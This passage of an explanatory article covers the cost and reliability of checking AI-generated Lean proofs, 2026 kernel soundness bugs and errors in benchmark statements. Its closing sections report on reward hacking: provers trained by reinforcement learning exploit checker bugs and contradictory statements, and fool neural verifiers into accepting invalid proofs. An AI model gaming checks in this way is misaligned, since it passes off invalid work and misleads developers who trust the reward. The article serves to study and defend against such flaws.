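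OpenAI's release of October 2026 may be the largest example. It contains a broad range of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on how many problems it attempted. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, which suggests that the model usually found a proof in words first.

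If so, the release is impressive evidence that models can make discoveries by reasoning at length, but weaker evidence that long reasoning helps them write Lean. Three hours of computing could mean one very long chain of thought or many shorter ones with a model choosing among them. The announcement doesn't include a breakdown of that figure or the amount of computing used for the Lean versions.

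## What checking a proof costs and what it can miss

Lean checks only the code that a prover submits, not the reasoning that came before it. The compute spent on checking therefore grows with the number of proofs submitted, not with the length of the reasoning. Comparisons by token count leave out this compute, so they make strategies that submit large numbers of short proofs look more efficient than they are.

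### How fast Lean can check proofs

*Kimina-Prover Preview* reports a peak rate of 100 checks a second for its checking server on a machine with 64 processor cores. In *Kimina Lean Server*, Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025) timed the server on 9,419 valid proofs from a public dataset and got about 20 checks a second with the same number of cores. Loading Mathlib is much of the work in a short check, so the server keeps Lean processes running with the library already loaded. Without this, the test took twice as long.

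Output from actual provers can be much slower to check. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, ran 64 Lean workers on proofs by three provers, including the 7B DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and managed only 0.835 a second. At these three rates, checking every attempt at miniF2F's 244 test problems would take:

| Checks per second | 32 attempts each (7,808 checks) | 1,024 attempts each (250,000 checks) | 8,192 attempts each (2 million checks) |
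|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 seconds | 42 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 20 | 6.5 minutes | 3.5 hours | 28 hours |
| 0.835 | 2.6 hours | 3.5 days | 28 days |

Much of the gap is probably due to differences in the proofs, though the machines also differed. On a sample from the same public dataset, Milikic and colleagues' system checked 5.6 proofs a second and the Kimina server checked 6.1.

For the 7B DeepSeek prover, 32 reasoned attempts solve slightly more of miniF2F than 1,024 direct ones. The direct attempts use about three times as many tokens but need 32 times as many checks. At the slowest checking rate, the direct attempts take three and a half days to check, while the reasoned ones take less than three hours.

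The break-even rule can include this cost. Suppose each check costs v, measured in direct attempts. A direct attempt then costs 1 + v and a reasoned one c + v, so the cost ratio falls from c to

(c + v) / (1 + v)

If a reasoning attempt takes ten times as much compute as a direct attempt, and checking a proof takes as much compute as a direct attempt, the ratio of total compute is 11/2, or 5.5. For a problem that direct mode solves 1% of the time, reasoning then has to succeed 5.4% of the time to break even, down from 9.6% when checking is ignored. This assumes that proofs from both modes take equally long to check, which may not hold if reasoning leads to longer proofs.

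*Compile to Compress* describes the compute needed for checking as negligible next to that needed to run the model, and Kimina-Prover's training needed only 640 cores for checking because the model took so long to write each proof. Both systems write thousands of tokens per attempt. Search-based provers run Lean after every tactic, and *Kimina-Prover Preview* reports that earlier ones typically needed thousands of cores. The search system *VERITAS* (2026) reduces this overhead by putting all the candidates for a step into one file, so that Lean loads Mathlib only once for all of them.

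Checking can still slow training when processors are scarce. In Milikic and colleagues' training runs, scoring a batch of 1,024 proofs took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step, even with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Going from 64 to 96 workers sped up checking by less than 1%, because a few slow proofs determined when the batch finished.

A shorter time limit helps with this but rejects some valid proofs. Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 proofs that had timed out, allowing up to ten minutes for each. Lean finished checking 797 of them, and 58% of those were valid. Cutting the limit to 13 seconds during training lowered the trained prover's pass@1 on miniF2F from 62.4% to 59.8%.

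*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which used a different prover, found that a time limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, but 15 seconds was better overall than 30. The paper's explanation is that a tight limit teaches the model to write concise proofs. Either way, the time limit is one way the length of a proof, though not of the reasoning, affects the reward.

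Research projects take even longer to check. A fresh check of the Lean code for *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), a theoretical paper about neural networks, typically takes 10 to 25 minutes, including the time to fetch Lean and Mathlib. At that speed, thousands of complete checks per theorem would take too long. An agent working on such a project has to compile small pieces, and it has more reason to think before it submits anything.

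### What a passed check establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean does not check whether the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, goes through the questions to ask about AI-written code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives the example of a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. This mistake does little harm, since no valid proof could exist. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous because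 a proof of the easier statement will pass.

Code can also prove something other than the advertised result. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers who see "checked in Lean" may assume that it did.

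The definitions behind a statement matter as much as its wording. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. These include the definitions of all the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence here because leaving a group out of the list would make the theorem false, but a proof would be much weaker evidence for a theorem that a bad definition could make trivial.

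Checking a proof also requires compiling the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the company's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of RAM.

The next test is whether the proof adds any assumptions. Typing `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by earlier results. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain at most three names: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard parts of Lean's logic. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof of the theorem or of a result it depends on is unfinished. A name containing `_native` means the proof relies on running compiled code, and any other name is an assumption somebody added.

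This command can't detect a misleading statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which one line of code redefines + on the natural numbers as multiplication, and the next proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The theorem is true under the new definition and its proof uses no suspicious axiom, but Lean still displays it as 1 + 0 = 0.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, catches this trick. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a separate solution file. Comparator then does three things:

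- It checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use.
- It rejects any axiom that isn't on a permitted list.
- It builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the proof, and has a kernel check the exported version outside the sandbox.

In its strictest setting, comparator also runs several independently written kernels. Lean's manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Some benchmarks have adopted it. For example, Reservoir's *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the proof. The user still has to trust the challenge file and the sandbox, and to assume that no single bug affects all the kernels.

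### The soundness bugs of 2026

That last assumption came into question in the summer of 2026. A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement, and one such proof is enough to "prove" any theorem.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of `False`. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a post-mortem in August, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

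The bug concerned data types that contain other data types. Such a type can have a parameter that never appears in its contents. The kernel dropped these parameters at one stage without checking them, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. Ordinary Lean code goes through the front end, which does check them, so exploiting the bug required a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

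Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used a kernel bug to prove that 0 = 1, and `#print axioms` reported no axioms. The bug could also be used to get past comparator, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). They show that version 4.32.2 had included the fix since 28 July, although Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release had it.

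The Collatz proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug, but the version that accepted the proof had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Checking with a second kernel still makes forgery much harder if both kernels are up to date. The setup instructions for comparator on Reservoir, Lean's package index, include a sample configuration with nanoda turned off.

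There were other kernel bugs that summer:

- In July, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also needed a metaprogram, but it couldn't get past comparator (The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) has the fix).
- The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several more fixes, including a second bug that could get past comparator unless an external kernel ran as well.
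- Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another, found with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent wrote two working exploits for it. Nanoda caught both, but it accepted a false proof based on a separate bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed both kernel bugs on 21 August.

De Moura's comment on the Collatz case, as Brossard reports it, was "This is going to keep happening."

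*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a different kind of bug. Lean can settle some claims by native evaluation, in which it compiles a program, runs it and trusts the result. This is fast, but it requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. For a one-byte slice of a string at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. The company combined the two results to derive a contradiction and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

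The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0-rc1 fixed it. The bug was outside the kernel, and `#print axioms` exposes it by listing an extra axiom for native evaluation, so a checker that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

The Collatz repository is the only published proof identified in these notices as relying on a kernel bug, and Trail of Bits wrote its own proof as a demonstration. Brossard nevertheless advised organisations using Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs. The practical risk was probably small for the provers in the earlier comparisons, since they mostly write ordinary tactic proofs. The `apply?` bug did more damage to published results, even though the kernel never accepted a false proof because of it.

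### Errors in benchmark statements

Wrong statements are much more common than kernel bugs. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 problems in miniF2F's test and validation sets. They found discrepancies in more than half, corrected over 300 Lean statements, and identified 16 problems that were impossible to prove as written.

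Thirteen of those 16 are in the test set, so the best possible score on the version examined is 231 out of 244, or 94.7%. Systems with reported scores of 97% or 99% must have been tested on a version with at least some of these problems fixed.

More often, the errors made problems easier. Some statements left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption, and others gave away an answer that contestants had to find. Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. In the first, the formal and informal statements match, but the answer may still appear. The second restores the original competition wording for problems from the IMO and the AMC, including the choices in multiple-choice questions. With 32 attempts, the scores on the test sets were:

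| Prover | Original | Corrected | Competition wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every prover scored between 5 and 10 points lower on the first corrected version of the benchmark, so the original had exaggerated what they could do. Their ranking didn't change. The losses were largest on 45 test problems that the original had drastically simplified. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 37 of them before correction and 27 afterwards.

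The automatic checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran on ProverBench raised 4,833 warnings across five benchmarks and their variants. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checked proof that something was wrong. Variants of a benchmark share problems, so these totals count some problems several times and aren't an error rate.

An earlier version of a CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions. The problem required N to be the smallest period of a sequence, so the formal statement assumed that no number below N was a period, but under its definition 0 is always a period. A prover could therefore derive the conclusion from the contradiction without doing the combinatorics. A missing assumption can instead make a statement unprovable. A ProofNet exercise in linear algebra omitted the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs.

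Training data has the same problem on a larger scale, because developers usually produce their millions of formal problems by machine translation. Ospanov and colleagues had a language model and human Lean experts judge whether a system called Herald had correctly translated miniF2F's test problems. The model accepted 97.5% of the translations, and the experts accepted 62.7%. For a better translator from the Kimina team, the model accepted 98.4% and the experts 90.6%. Roughly one in ten of that translator's problems was still wrong, and the model missed most of the errors.

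### Why training finds the flaws

A person who notices a contradiction in a problem's assumptions will usually report it, but reinforcement learning does not reward a model for doing so, because the reward depends only on whether the proof passes.

Under GRPO, a bug in the proof checker does more harm when the problem is impossible. Suppose a training statement is false and its assumptions are consistent, so no valid proof exists. If one attempt in a group of eight exploits the bug, it gets the same advantage, +2.65, as a single correct proof would. A filter that keeps problems the model sometimes solves will also keep this one, so the model is trained further on the exploit.

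*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies the general case mathematically. A model's average reward is the share of its answers that the verifier accepts, whether they are correct or wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, accepted correct proofs fall from 40% to 35% of attempts while accepted wrong ones rise from 2% to 15%. The average reward rises from 42% to 50%, so a developer who watches only the reward will see progress. The paper works out conditions under which training moves a model in this direction.

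*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this outside formal proof, in a setting with an exact checker. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checkers, while the exact checker also scored every output. With one of the flawed checkers, the model ended up with a lower true score than a model trained on exact rewards in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats.

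Milikic and colleagues tried to speed up training by replacing some of Lean's proof checks with predictions from neural networks. The smallest network was fast, processing 264 proofs a second. But after the prover had trained against it for 250 steps, the network accepted 99.6% of the invalid proofs the prover wrote. A larger network accepted 74.1%.

A combination of two networks was more reliable. It accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs early in training and 28.9% at the end, and the resulting prover was about as good as one trained on Lean's verdicts alone. Training steps were also about 31% shorter, though Lean still supplied about 43% of the verdicts. Lean checked the final test proofs, so the networks' mistakes couldn't inflate the reported score.

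The 7B DeepSeek prover's suspect PutnamBench proofs came mostly from direct mode, so a model doesn't need long reasoning to learn an exploit. Long reasoning could still make exploits easier to find, because a model can use it to work out how the checker behaves. The reward can't discourage this, because Lean doesn't check the reasoning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final test. Those checks take more time per proof, which adds up most for a prover that submits thousands of short attempts.
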